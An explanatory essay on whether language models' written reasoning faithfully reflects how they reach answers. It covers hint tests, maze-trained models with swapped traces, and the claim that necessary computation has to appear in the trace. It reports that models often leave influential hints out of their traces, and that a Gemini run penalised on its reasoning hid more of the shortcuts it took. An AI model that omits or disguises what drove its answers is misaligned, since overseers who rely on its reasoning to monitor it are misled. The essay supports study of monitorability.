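Most tests of faithfulness in models use hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask the question again, but first say that a Stanford professor favors a different answer, chosen at random from the other options. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

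Nisbett and Wilson ran much the same test on people. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting more of them to say "Tide". On average, eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers, and said things like "My mother uses Tide".

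At those rates, though, about half the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so a student's mother may really have been the reason. Researchers can't ask the same student again without the word pair, but they can do this with a model, which makes the test fairer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Overall, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced them.

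Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, nearly twice its score in Chen's study. The scoring method matters too. A second method raised the average to 82.6% and reversed the order of two OLMo models. The larger model scored 81% and the smaller 57% under the main judge, but they scored 72% and 80% under the second method.

Random variation can also make models look worse. Suppose a model switches to option C 3% of the time when simply asked again, and 20% of the time when given the hint. Then 15% of the switches made with the hint had nothing to do with the professor, and an honest trace of those need not mention the professor. Chen's team adjusted their scores for this.

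*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes a more basic objection, that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who similarly thought think-aloud reports were fairly reliable about what they included but not about what they left out. On this view, a trace that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

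That seems right if the rest of the trace describes what the model did. But suppose the trace argues from chemistry to C, and without the professor's hint the model would have argued just as smoothly for B. A reader would think the chemistry had decided the answer, much as the shoppers thought quality had decided theirs. Mentioning the hint doesn't settle the question either, since a model could mention a hint that didn't influence it.

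### Traces from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied traces that a program can check line by line. They trained models to find paths through mazes, using records of a standard search method called A\*. This method keeps a list of squares to explore and ranks each by the number of steps taken to reach it plus an estimate of the steps remaining. A square five steps from the start and an estimated seven from the goal scores 12.

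*Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares models trained only on mazes and their solutions with models trained with a correct A\* trace before each solution. It also tests traces swapped between mazes, so that a model saw one maze, then a search through a different maze, then the right path through the first. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that some of these nonsensical traces maintained or even improved performance. Models trained on correct traces did not always write valid ones.

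The swapped traces described searches of the wrong mazes, so they must have helped in some other way. They may have given the model more room to compute, like the rows of dots, or a consistent pattern that was easy to fit, as the group suggests. The group concludes that researchers should stop calling such text "thinking".

The experiment shows that a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean, so better answers are not evidence of faithfulness. The experiment is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because the maze models learned to imitate one format for one kind of puzzle. Kambhampati's group replies that reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so there is little reason to expect it to make traces more valid. This argument depends on whether a model can get the right answer with an invalid trace.

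### Work that has to be written down

On hard tasks, a model often can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps. For example, a model that can't combine all 1,000 cup shuffles in one pass has to write down the order of the cups as it goes. If someone changes the order it wrote after shuffle 500, the final order will change too. The written reasoning is part of the calculation, so it has to contain the intermediate results in some form.

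By contrast, a model can take a hint without working anything out, since it can read that the professor favours C and write C. Hint tests therefore look at cases where the model needs the trace least. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that computes it, and argued that a model has much more trouble leaving the computation out of its trace.

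Chen's team found lower faithfulness on the harder of their two sets of questions. A hint is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one, so this result doesn't test the argument about necessary work, though it seems to contradict it.

The argument has limits. A model might write the necessary results in a form that people can't read. It might also record every step of a calculation but not why it chose that calculation. The tasks that require writing also change as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

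### When the reasoning has a reader

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

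A penalty on the text rewards any change that makes the text look better, whether or not the model takes fewer shortcuts. Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had warned of the same problem in 2025, after deliberately penalising a model's reasoning in an experiment.

Cookbook authors face a similar pressure. If an editor rejected every recipe that called for frying onions for 45 minutes, the published recipes would say 10 minutes, even though the onions would still take 45. In the model's case, training made the penalised sentences less likely, whether or not the model cared what a reader thought of it.

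People also censor themselves when they write. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1972 study of a creativity test in which written answers differed markedly from spoken ones in number and character. The study linked writing with evaluation and censorship. In their own instructions, Ericsson and Simon try to reduce this pressure by telling people to concentrate on the task and not explain themselves to anyone.

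Even without the penalty, training can still shape a model's reasoning traces to suit readers. DeepSeek's annotators prepared conversational examples that made R1's traces easier to read, but a model that learns from such examples also learns how reasoning is supposed to sound.
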